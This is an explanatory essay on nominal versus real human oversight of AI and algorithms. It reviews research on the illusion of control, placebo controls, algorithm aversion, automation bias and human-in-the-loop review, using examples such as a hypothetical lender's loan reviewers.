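# Nominal human control over AI: why it reassures people and how to tell it from real oversight

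## What nominal control means and why control reassures people

Nominal control over an AI system is a power to adjust, approve or override the system that exists on paper or on screen but has little or no effect on outcomes. It may take the form of a setting for customers, permission for an analyst to correct a forecast, or a duty for an employee to sign off on whatever the software recommends. Organisations have a reason to offer such powers because people accept an algorithm more readily when they or someone else appears to control it.

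Since about 1970, psychologists have studied how believing they are in control affects people who face pain, noise or a gamble. Researchers on automation, and later lawyers and regulators, have studied what a person supervising a machine needs in order to catch its mistakes. Both kinds of research are relevant to nominal control because people can feel in control when they aren't, and people who feel reassured have less reason to check.

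Real oversight, which laws often call meaningful, is the opposite of nominal control. It is human involvement that can change decisions before they take effect and actually prevents errors. Both conditions are necessary. A bank employee who has full authority to reverse decisions but never notices a bad one prevents no errors. A colleague who spots every bad decision but sees the file only after the customer has received the decision letter is too late to change anything.

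Some nominal controls are also placebo controls, meaning that their users believe they work. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Does That Button Really Work, Or Is It a Placebo?*, which retells BBC reporting, office thermostats are often there to stop staff from calling the landlord, and New York City deactivated its pedestrian crossing buttons long ago. The article gives no counts, so it is hard to know how common dead buttons are. A disconnected thermostat is a placebo control for an office worker who feels warmer after turning it, but only a nominal control for a colleague who knows it is disconnected.

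*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes slot machines with a "stopper" button that lets the player brake the spinning reels. The machine fixes the win or loss when the reels start to spin, so the button cannot affect it, yet many gamblers who win after pressing it feel strongly that they caused the win. An AI equivalent would be a slider in a social media app that promises a different feed but only shuffles the same posts.

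Psychologists have a simple measure of how much control a person really has. Take an outcome *O* and two things the person could do, *R*₁ and *R*₂. The amount of control is the gap between the chance of the outcome after one action and its chance after the other:

ΔP = |Pr(*O* | *R*₁) − Pr(*O* | *R*₂)|

ΔP runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (complete control). Suppose the walk signal comes within a minute 80% of the time when a pedestrian presses the button, and 80% of the time when nobody does. Then ΔP is 0, even though the signal usually follows a press.

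People's sense of control does not track this number well. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* (Buetti and Lleras, 2012) describes the typical result. A person presses one of two keys to try to make a happy face appear instead of a sad one. If happy faces appear 75% of the time whichever key the person presses, the person reports having had some control. If they appear 25% of the time, the person reports little or none, even though ΔP is 0 in both cases. A control that has no effect is therefore most convincing where things usually go well anyway.

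### Three forms of control over AI

A user's setting is the simplest form of control. The same person holds the control and is reassured by it. To find out whether the control is nominal, someone has to change the setting and see whether the system behaves differently.

Professionals who are allowed to adjust a forecast usually have real power over it, but that power may be very small. A sales manager who can move an algorithm's estimate by a few points in either direction can change the number, but may not change any decision based on it. Forecasting experiments have studied how little room for adjustment people need before they accept the algorithm.

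When there is a human in the loop, a person must act before an automated decision or action takes effect. This person, the reviewer, is asked to confirm, change or reject what the system recommends or proposes to do. The arrangement mostly reassures other people, such as loan applicants, patients, managers and regulators, who hear that a human looks at every case but cannot see how the review is done. A reviewer can have complete formal authority and still have only nominal control. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, human review may preserve oversight in name only.

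Even a reviewer who has all of these may go wrong through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci describe one way this bias could grow. Each satisfactory use of a system makes people rely on it a little more, whether or not they have gained any independent reason to, and serious failures may be too rare to reduce that reliance again. They offer this as a framework and have not measured how often it happens.

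### A lender with two reviewers

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system that recommends whether to approve or reject 1,000 loan applications a week. It gets 50 of them wrong, recommending approval for some applicants who cannot repay and rejection for others who could. Two reviewers, with 40 hours a week between them, must confirm each recommendation before it takes effect.

Forty hours leaves 2.4 minutes per application. In that time a reviewer has to open the file, read it, form a view, compare that view with the recommendation and record a decision. One recommendation in 20 is wrong, so the reviewer sees a wrong one every 48 minutes on average, and it looks no different from the others.

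Suppose the reviewers never override the system, meaning they never decide against its recommendation. Their approval rate (the share of all recommendations they accept) is 100%, and their catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations they override) is 0%. The lender makes the same 950 right decisions and 50 wrong ones as it would without reviewers, but it can still truthfully tell every applicant that a member of staff confirmed the decision.

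The written procedure would be the same if the reviewers caught 40 of the 50 errors. The reviewers may not feel the difference either, because most of their approvals are correct in both cases. The share is 95% if they override nothing and about 99% if they catch 40 errors and leave the correct recommendations alone. This resembles the frequent happy faces in the two-key experiment, but the comparison is an inference, and the experiment did not involve reviewers.

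### What belief in control does to stress

The idea that believing they have control calms people, even when they don't have it, goes back to a 1970 experiment by the psychologists James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel. They gave volunteers a series of painful six-second electric shocks and had them press a switch as soon as each one began. They then told half of the volunteers that reacting quickly enough would shorten the coming shocks, and told the other half only that the coming shocks would be shorter. Both groups then got the same three-second shocks, however fast they pressed. The volunteers who believed their own speed had shortened the shocks showed less stress, as measured by the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises when people sweat.

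Later work narrowed the finding. Buetti and Lleras, reviewing this experiment and its successors, conclude that the clearest benefit is that people who believe they have control are calmer while they wait for the unpleasant event. The evidence about the event itself conflicts. Some experiments found more bodily arousal under perceived control and others found less, and several found no benefit in people's overall ratings of pain and stress. But people who believed they had control were willing to endure more, which means that a false sense of control can lead someone to put up with more of a bad thing.

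At about the same time, David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to loud bursts of noise and gave some of them a switch that they were told would stop it. *Will's World Control* (2011), a popular retelling in Squash Magazine, reports that the group with the switch worked faster and made fewer mistakes, even though almost no one pressed it. The magazine is a weak source for the experiment's design, and it leaves out when the benefit appeared. *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress on Eating* (Klein, Faraday and Quigley, 2004) reports that the harm appeared after the noise had ended, when people tolerated less frustration, gave up sooner and did worse on tasks. These after-effects were weaker in people who had believed they could control the noise. They were also weaker when the noise was merely predictable, which suggests that control may help partly by giving people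 a better idea of what is coming.

The control in the two experiments was empty in different ways. Geer and his colleagues lied about what the volunteers' reactions did. Glass and Singer gave people a switch as a way out, but people didn't press it, so it hardly mattered to them whether it was connected. Both kinds of empty control occur with AI. The shuffling slider is like the first, while the lender's reviewers, who may reject any recommendation but never do, are closer to the second.

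Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow (1989) directly tested how believing in control affects anxiety as a patient would describe it, which wasn't the main subject of either earlier experiment. Twenty patients with panic disorder spent 15 minutes breathing air enriched with 5.5% carbon dioxide, which can bring on panic. The researchers told all of them that they could reduce the gas by turning a dial on the chair whenever a light in front of them was on. The light stayed on throughout for ten patients and never came on for the other ten. The dial did nothing, but the patients who believed they had control reported fewer and milder panic symptoms, less anxiety and fewer catastrophic thoughts, and they were less likely to report a panic attack.

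That experiment is one of the cleanest demonstrations of a placebo control, but a later team did not get the same result. *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation* (1999) describes an experiment in which 37 panic patients and 16 healthy volunteers each watched one of three instructional videotapes. One tape taught viewers to use a dial that lowered the carbon dioxide. Raters who did not know which tape a patient had seen judged whether a panic attack occurred. Patients with the dial panicked about as often as the other patients and rated their anxiety no lower. The experiment differed from the earlier one because the dial worked and part of the session used a stronger mixture. It was also small. The paper reports a 53% to 67% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Still, the blind raters and taped instructions removed one way the experimenters' expectations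 could have shaped the answers. The calming effect of a false dial is best treated as plausible but unsettled.

### Langer and the illusion of control

Ellen Langer gave the wider phenomenon its name in a 1975 paper, "The Illusion of Control". She defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. In her best-known study, office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, which was a card with a football player on it. According to Clark and Wohl, 27 people chose their card and the experimenter gave cards to the other 26. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back and asked each person to name a price. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, while those who had been given one asked for $1.96.

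Another of her six studies gave people no choice and instead varied how involved they were. Some people learned their three lottery numbers over successive days, while others learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone a swap into a different lottery with clearly better odds. 64% of the highly involved group kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. This may be the more troubling result for AI, since the people who felt more involved were also more likely to turn down a better option.

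Both results rest on what people did with a ticket, and people may keep a ticket for reasons other than thinking it will win. They may like the player on the card, or fear regretting the sale if the ticket wins. The results have also replicated poorly. Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coin tosses and dice. Anton Kühberger and three colleagues reported in 1995 that none of their four attempts had worked. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes that passage with approval. In Chodzynska (2020), telling people the true odds of a lottery reduced the illusion without removing it, and Langer's finding that familiar symbols strengthen the illusion did not replicate.

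Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran the most thorough test in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*. They conducted 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in total and registered their plans in advance. They say they fully expected the effect to be robust when they began.

In the first nine experiments, some participants chose among equivalent options, such as the numbers in a dice lottery or identical-looking chocolates, while others got one at random. The researchers asked how likely people felt they were to win, how confident they were, how much of a bonus they would bet, and how much they expected to enjoy the chocolate. Choosing made no reliable difference to their answers. In the experiment with real chocolates, a further group could pick for themselves or leave it to chance, and 69% left it to chance.

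A null result could mean that the questions weren't sensitive enough, so in the tenth experiment the researchers compared a useless choice with a useful one. When all six lottery numbers had the same 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet $0.18 on average. When the numbers had different, known chances from 10% to 60%, choosers bet $0.25 and non-choosers $0.20, so the measure could detect real control.

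An apparent illusion did turn up when the researchers asked for explicit probabilities. In a lottery with a prize in one of three boxes, people who had picked their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, and people who had been given one put theirs at 32.1%. But 76% of participants in that experiment gave their box exactly its fair chance, so a minority produced the whole gap. The last two experiments show that the gap came from beliefs people held before they chose. The researchers told some people that all the boxes were equally likely to win, then asked for their estimates before anyone had a box. A third of these people in one experiment, and 26% in the other, already favoured some boxes over others. Making a choice did not raise the estimate for the favourite box. Someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will take it when allowed to, and will then report good odds.

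Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone changes very little, but they ask whether this version of Langer's argument is a straw man. Real lottery players pick birthdays or avoid runs like 1-2-3-4-5-6, so they too bring beliefs to their choices. In their view, choice was always just one of several things that can make a game seem to involve more than chance. Klusowski and colleagues say they did not test active involvement, familiarity or competition, any of which might still cause an illusion of control.

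The claim that handing people a choice is enough to make them feel in control of the result therefore fails. This dispute doesn't extend to the stress experiments. Someone in authority told Geer's volunteers and the 1989 panic patients that their action *worked*, while Klusowski and colleagues told people in the box lotteries of their last two experiments that the boxes were equal. If that difference matters, an option on a screen should reassure people little by itself, and more when they are told that it has an effect. The lender makes this kind of statement when it writes to applicants that a member of staff confirms every decision. But the applicant does not hold the control, and none of these experiments tested whether people are reassured by control that someone else holds.

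### Stress, satisfaction, trust and use are different outcomes

Most of this work did not measure anxiety, so it can't be summed up as showing that control makes people less anxious. Geer's team recorded skin conductance, Glass and Singer looked at persistence and errors, and Langer looked at prices and swaps. Studies of people and algorithms usually measure how satisfied people are with a process, how much they trust the system, and whether they are willing to use it.

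These can change independently, as can feelings that seem closely related. In *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans*, ten healthy volunteers sat through 100-decibel noise on two days, once with control over it and once without. Without control, they reported more helplessness, tension, anxiety and depression, and had more of a stress hormone in their blood. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) tested 168 young adults and found more mixed results. One group could end bursts of noise and mild shocks by learning the right key. Another group believed they could too, but their keys did nothing. Real control reduced helplessness, but anxiety rose by about the same amount in both groups.

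The researchers then sorted the 130 people who had faced the noise and shocks by how much control they *felt* they had. Those who felt little control reported more helplessness and a larger rise in depressed mood, after allowing for whether their keys worked. The link may not be causal, because the researchers had not randomly assigned how much control people felt, and those who felt little had also sat through slightly more of the noise and shocks.

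The dead keys did not convince people for long, either. On a seven-point scale, people with working keys rated their control at 3.4, while the two subgroups with dead keys rated theirs at 2.7 and 2.2. The experimenters had timed the noise and shocks so that they noticeably continued after a key press. A placebo control works only if the user rarely sees that it had no effect.

A survey might find that applicants trust the lender's process more, or are more willing to apply, when they hear about the reviewers. That finding would not establish whether applicants worry any less while they wait for the answer.

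## Why people accept an algorithm they can barely adjust

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this preference in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people choosing between a statistical model and a human forecaster are especially wary of the model after watching it make forecasts, even if they saw it beat the human. People lose confidence in a model faster than in a person when both make the same mistake.

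Few algorithms escape this reaction, because most things worth forecasting are partly unpredictable and people will eventually see even a good model err. In a 2009 survey by Vrieze and Grove, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for clinical predictions, although researchers had found for decades that such formulas forecast better than people in many fields.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts slightly. *Management Science* published the paper in 2018, and later authors usually cite it by that year. Its three studies are the main evidence that a very small amount of control is enough for people to accept an algorithm.

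### Forecasting students' test scores

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school seniors on a standardised maths test. For each student they saw nine facts, such as the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. They could also use a statistical model that used the same nine facts and was based on data from thousands of students. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

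Participants earned a bonus for accuracy on top of their pay for attending. The bonus was $5 if their forecasts missed by no more than 5 percentiles on average, and it fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles, down to nothing beyond 25. An average miss of 17.5 would earn $2.

The researchers put each participant under one of four rules:

- Some could use either the model's forecasts exactly as they stood or only their own.
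- Some had the same choice, but if they took the model they could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.
- Some could overrule the model in 10 of the 20 cases, by any amount, if they took it.
- The rest saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked, so they had no choice to make in advance.

Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they could not change it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule it in 10 cases. These last two groups also made smaller errors and earned more than the group with the fixed model. This was because more of them relied on a model that could outperform them, not because they were better forecasters.

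Study 2 gave the same task to 816 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust the forecasts at all, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, with no detectable difference between the loosest limit and the tightest.

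With about 200 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true gap in acceptance of up to roughly 12 points between the widest limit and the narrowest, so people may care somewhat about how much control they get. But even the smallest allowance raised acceptance by 21 points.

### How much a two-point limit can change

Let *m* be the model's forecast for a student, *t* the student's true percentile and *d* the adjustment, which can be at most 2 in either direction. The adjusted forecast misses by |*m* + *d* − *t*|. This can differ from the model's own miss, |*m* − *t*|, by no more than the size of *d*. If no single miss can change by more than 2 percentiles, the average can't either:

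17.5 − 2 = 15.5 ≤ average error ≤ 17.5 + 2 = 19.5

To cut the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles, a person would have to move all 20 forecasts by the full two percentiles in the right direction, and even that would remove only 11% of the error. Participants with the two-percentile limit who chose to use the model moved its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Someone who does that and picks the right direction 60% of the time reduces the average error by about 1.33 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.27 percentiles, to about 17.2.

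The bonus rules make this control look even smaller. Study 2 paid $0.20 for any average error above 15 and up to 20 percentiles. The model's stated average error was 17.5, and the two-point allowance could move that only to between 15.5 and 19.5, so the best and worst adjustments earned the same bonus. The model's error varied between sets of students, so two points could change the bonus for someone near a threshold. But people with a typical set had only nominal control over their pay.

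People didn't use all of their control. The average adjustment was 5.00 percentiles under the ten-point limit and 2.61 under the five-point limit. This surprised the researchers. If people wanted to move forecasts by about 5 percentiles when allowed 10, those limited to 5 or 2 should often have come close to their limit. Instead, they seem to have scaled their changes to the limit, which suggests, but does not prove, that they were not correcting particular mistakes they had noticed.

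### Satisfaction and later use

In the first two studies, people committed to a forecasting method before they had tried the model. In Study 3, they chose after a first round of ten forecasts. In that round, half of the 818 participants had to use the model's numbers unchanged, a quarter could adjust each number by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change the numbers freely. Participants then rated the method, learned how far off their forecasts had been, and picked a method for ten more.

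People who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than those who could not. They were also slightly more confident that it had performed well, but that difference could be due to chance. Limiting adjustments to ten points left people no less satisfied than letting them adjust freely. After the feedback, more than 80% of people in every group chose to keep using the model in some form, and adjusting it was the most popular choice.

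More surprisingly, 30% of the people who had been free to adjust the model in the first round now chose to use it with no adjustments at all, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having some control apparently made people more willing to give it up. But Dietvorst and colleagues point out that the group with the fixed model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how inaccurate those would have been.

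Because everyone in the first round had to start from the model's forecasts, that round also showed how adjustments affected accuracy. Adjusting within ten percentiles made no detectable difference, and adjusting freely made the forecasts worse.

### The case for slight control

Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people often spoil an algorithm's forecasts when they adjust them. Their argument is that people lose more by refusing the algorithm altogether. A rough calculation with figures from two of their studies supports this. In the second round of Study 3, people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles on average. Suppose everyone without the model misses by that much, and the model misses by 17.5. If 47% of people use the fixed model, the average error across the whole group is

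0.47 × 17.5 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.2

Now let 68% use the model with a two-point allowance, and suppose they all make the worst possible use of it by moving every forecast two points in the wrong direction:

0.68 × 19.5 + 0.32 × 24.5 = 21.1

The group still does slightly better. If the adjustments do no harm, the average error falls to 19.7. The calculation is only illustrative, because the people who chose their own forecasts in Study 3 may have been worse forecasters than the rest. Its direction matches the results of Study 2, where all three groups with an allowance made smaller errors than the group without one.

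The researchers conclude that managers should let staff make small corrections to an algorithm's output instead of making them accept or reject the algorithm whole. This is sound advice where the algorithm performs better than the staff and has the same information. Where forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks, a tight limit on corrections may shut out useful ones, as the researchers say.

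Evidence from workplaces gives that exception some weight. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research with data from a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were scarce or conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compares case lists drawn up by managers and by an algorithm at Peru's national environmental enforcement agency. Analysts finished 5 percentage points fewer of their cases on time when the algorithm replaced the managers. The experiment removed the managers' discretion over the lists entirely, so it does not test narrowly limited discretion, but it does show that discretion can be worth keeping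 for its effect on the work and not just as a way to win people over.

### Replications and failures

The main effect has appeared in several other tasks. In an earlier working paper with nearly the same title, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report a study in which 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. When participants could not change the model's rankings, 47% chose to use it, compared with 75% when they could adjust them by up to five ranks. The published main text omits this study, so the study that varied the adjustment limit is Study 3 in the working paper and Study 2 in the published version.

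Other teams have found much the same. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 people at a German university forecast a share price in ten rounds, with a bonus for accuracy. When they could not change the forecasting computer's numbers, 44% chose to use it. When they could change each number by up to €5, on a share worth about €100, 69% did, and they changed the numbers by €2.11 on average. The most recent replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), was preregistered and asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. Among those who had to choose whether to use a model, 51.1% chose it when it was fixed and 73.9% when they could adjust it.

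| Study and task | Model's average error | Largest adjustment allowed | Limit as a share of the error | Chose the fixed model | Chose the adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1, test scores | 17.5 percentiles | 10 | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Study 2, test scores | 17.5 percentiles | 10 | 57% | 47% | 71% |
| Study 2, test scores | 17.5 percentiles | 5 | 29% | 47% | 71% |
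| Study 2, test scores | 17.5 percentiles | 2 | 11% | 47% | 68% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, working paper, airline passengers | 4.3 ranks | 5 | 116% | 47% | 75% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues, share prices | €13.40 | €5 | 37% | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, bike rentals | 80 bikes | 50 | 63% | 51% | 74% |

Both outside replications in the table allowed corrections that were large compared with the model's typical error, and neither compared a wide limit with a narrow one. They confirm that people prefer a model they can adjust, but they don't test the stronger claim that people hardly care how *much* they can adjust it. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from Study 2 and from a supplementary study in which the same researchers varied how many forecasts people could overrule.

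Bohlen's team also showed half of the participants charts of how temperature, time of day and the other inputs affected the model's predictions. Among participants who could then choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the charts chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't, a difference well within chance. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw. Explaining the model may therefore help a little, but letting people change its answer clearly helped more.

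Letting people influence what goes into a model has worked less reliably. In the share-price experiment, a third group could set how much weight the computer gave to market sentiment. In that group, 58% chose the computer's version, compared with 44% for the fixed version, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* reports that letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, while letting them change the inputs did not. Giving people control over the results as well as the process had no further benefit.

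At least one recent study, the conference poster *Algorithm Aversion Persists* (Kilburn and Jackson, 2025), found that letting people customise a decision aid had no significant effect on how much they trusted it, while earlier experience with such an aid lowered trust. The study measured trust, whereas the experiments that found a benefit counted choices, and people may well choose a tool they don't trust much. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on various remedies for algorithm aversion, puts their average effect at 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. The increase of more than 20 points from adjustability looks large by comparison.

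### Why so little control might be enough

Study 2 doesn't fit the simplest explanation well, which is that people want accurate forecasts and expect to fix some of the model's errors. If that were the reason, someone who expects to miss by more than 17.5 percentiles should take the model whether or not it is adjustable. Someone who expects to miss by less than 15.5 should refuse it even with a two-point allowance, because adjustments that small can't bring the model's error below 15.5. Only people who expect to miss by an amount between those figures have a reason to switch. A ten-point allowance extends that range down to 7.5, so it ought to win over many more people. But the two-point allowance raised the share who chose the model by 21 percentage points, and the ten-point allowance raised it by only 3 more.

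Accuracy could still explain the result if about a fifth of the participants thought they were slightly more accurate than the model. This is possible because they had recently heard the figure of 17.5 and had little other information. For these people, being allowed to make even a tiny adjustment would be enough to make them choose the model.

Dietvorst and colleagues favor the explanation that people want *some* control over the outcome but have little interest in more. Gubaydullina and colleagues think people want the final say, which would explain why control over the model's inputs did less to increase acceptance. But the gap between their 69% and 58% is small enough to be chance in groups of about 50. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) similarly describes handing over a decision as a trade in which people give up agency for a better outcome. On that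 view, being allowed to adjust a forecast by two points is attractive because it gives back a little agency while barely making the forecast worse.

Neither account requires an illusion of control. Before choosing, participants in Studies 1 and 2 had to type a sentence stating exactly what they could change. They may have overestimated how much a two-percentile change would help them, but nobody misled them about how much they could change.

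The effect may have little to do with algorithms. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst's team offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised acceptance of the person's from 21% to 41%, and of the model's from 46% to 69%. People seem reluctant to bind themselves to any imperfect source they can't correct. This is hard to describe as aversion to algorithms, because participants were more than twice as willing to commit to the model's fixed forecasts as to the person's.

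That last comparison is consistent with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which argues that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. Much of the apparent conflict with Dietvorst's findings comes from what the algorithm is compared with. Dietvorst's participants chose between a model and their own judgment, which people tend to favour over advice from anyone. People are more likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative is a stranger's advice.

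People still reject good advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with US Military Academy cadets on an aircraft identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice.

Workers may also reject advice because they worry about how relying on it looks to others. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations and told them that good feedback from an evaluator could lead to a longer contract. They followed the AI less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their work got worse. Someone with this worry might welcome being able to make small adjustments because it lets them show that they contributed, but none of the forecasting experiments tested that. Field evidence on such questions is still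 fairly limited. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* counts eight papers that used field experiments among the 39 in its *Management Science* collection.

### Why acceptance is not evidence of oversight

An organisation that wants people to use a good model can be glad that two points of control work as well as ten. For anyone trying to judge whether people are overseeing the model, the same finding is bad news. Suppose an auditor knows that a tool allows corrections of either 10 percentiles or 2, and considers both equally likely. The auditor then learns that a user, picked at random, agreed to use it. With the acceptance rates from Study 2, the probability that the limit is 10 becomes

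0.71 / (0.71 + 0.68) = 0.51

The auditor has learned almost nothing, even though one version of the tool lets the user make corrections up to five times as large as the other allows.

Greater acceptance does not guarantee better results either. In the airline study, 77% of participants chose the model when they could overrule it in 10 of 20 cases, compared with 47% when it was fixed. Yet the group that could overrule the model forecast no more accurately than the group offered the fixed one. Some who chose the model changed its forecasts so much that their results were mediocre, and those who turned it down did especially badly.

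In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an experiment that comes closer to oversight. They gave the test-score task to 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, and let them choose between recommendations from a model and from another person. Participants knew that the two sources were equally accurate. One group had to accept their chosen source's recommendations, while the other could change each one as much as they liked.

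People who couldn't adjust the model chose it 66% of the time. Letting people adjust it raised that by 7 percentage points and raised their confidence in the predictions they submitted from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale. But their predictions became slightly less accurate, with average error rising from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

These participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they didn't focus on the ones that most needed correcting. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter of recommendations, which missed the student's true percentile by at least 26. People adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the better ones, and their adjustments were smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles against 11.3. An observer who only counted interventions would have missed that people corrected the worst errors slightly less often and by smaller amounts.

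The experiment was a hard test of human judgment. Participants had only the information that the model had, and they got no feedback along the way. A recommendation could be badly wrong because a student had done far better or worse than the profile suggested, and participants could not tell this from the profile. Experienced staff with access to other evidence might do better. The participants still wanted human oversight. When asked whether a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

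Anyone who cares only about acceptance has a reason to give users even less control. Gubaydullina and colleagues observe that adjustments can make a good forecast worse, and suggest that future research might "merely give users the illusion of having control". That illusion might well get more people to use a better forecaster, but they would be unable to correct its mistakes.

The lender from the earlier example could get nearly the same result without deceiving anyone. Suppose its system scores each applicant out of 100 and recommends approval from 60 upwards, and the lender lets its two reviewers move any score by up to two points. They can then reverse a recommendation only if the score lies between 58 and just under 62. Say that 60 of the week's 1,000 applications fall in that range, including 5 of the 50 that the system gets wrong. Even reviewers who never made a mistake could catch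 only those 5, so their catch rate could not exceed 10%, however happy they were to work with the system.

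## Testing whether a setting does anything

Forecasters who may adjust a number by two points know their limit, but a user who moves a slider on a social media feed, or marks a video "not interested", usually doesn't know how much this will change what they see. Trying the setting doesn't show its effect, because the feed would have changed anyway and the user never sees the posts that would otherwise have appeared. Researchers measure the effect by comparing people or test accounts that differ only in the setting.

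### A slider that shuffled the posts

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider labelled "Popularity". Sometimes the slider worked, and sometimes it brought up posts at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The random slider, a placebo control, raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale compared with no slider.

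Users often blamed themselves when the posts didn't match what they had asked for, with both the working slider and the random one. People who think they misused a slider are unlikely to report it as broken, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a setting works. Blaming a reviewer can similarly hide a fault in the system under review.

Vaccaro's team also looked at how people managed their own feeds outside the experiment. Using the platforms' existing controls made little difference to their satisfaction. Many improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past posts they didn't want.

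### Four explanations for the effect

The experiment left open *why* a random slider would please anyone. A team that included Vaccaro returned to the question in a larger test. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds and then rate how much they had enjoyed it, how satisfied they were and how far they had felt in control. The participants came from a panel that recruits households at random, and they chose the topics of their feed. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five conditions:

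| Condition | What the setting did | People | Used the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No setting, posts in time order | – | 66 | – |
| No setting, posts in random order | – | 66 | – |
| Working slider | Each of seven positions showed posts in one band of popularity | 254 | 80 (32%) |
| Random slider | Each of seven positions showed a random seventh of the posts | 226 | 64 (28%) |
| Swap button | Swapped the first two threads in the feed | 150 | 43 (29%) |

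Both sliders were off at the start, so people who ignored them saw the same time-ordered feed as people in the first group. This allowed the researchers to separate four possible causes, each of which predicts a different result:

- If expectations are the cause, people who use either slider should feel more in control and therefore like the feed more.
- If people simply enjoy clicking and seeing something change, the swap button should also make them more satisfied, without making them feel more in control.
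- If people value having the option, the presence of a slider should please even those who leave it alone.
- If random order makes a feed more varied and surprising, people should prefer it even without a setting.

Average satisfaction was about the same in all five groups. The largest difference was between people with the working slider and people with a random feed and no setting. The researchers estimate that the working slider group was 0.13 points more satisfied on a 7-point scale, with a 96% probability that the gain is below 0.45. This comparison doesn't include the random slider, so any benefit from that placebo control was smaller.

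Any gain was limited to people who used a slider. Using the random slider raised the estimated chance that a person felt in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. This fits the explanation based on expectations. The swap button, the unused sliders and the random feed did not meaningfully raise satisfaction. Similarly, Klusowski and colleagues found that having a choice in a lottery rarely made people feel more likely to win.

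The evidence for the role of expectations is indirect, though. Hsu's team did not ask people what they expected, because asking can change the answer. People also chose whether to touch the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

### What the smaller result changes

Hsu and colleagues wondered whether they had found so little because their experiment differed from the 2018 one. They ran follow-ups with people who used Twitter at least monthly and combined the results with those of earlier participants who had browsed their own feeds, for a total of 123 people. Some tried several versions in turn, as in 2018, and some got a slider with no explanation beyond the word "Popularity". On average, people with the working slider were no more satisfied than people with no setting, and the plausible gain was at most 0.43 points.

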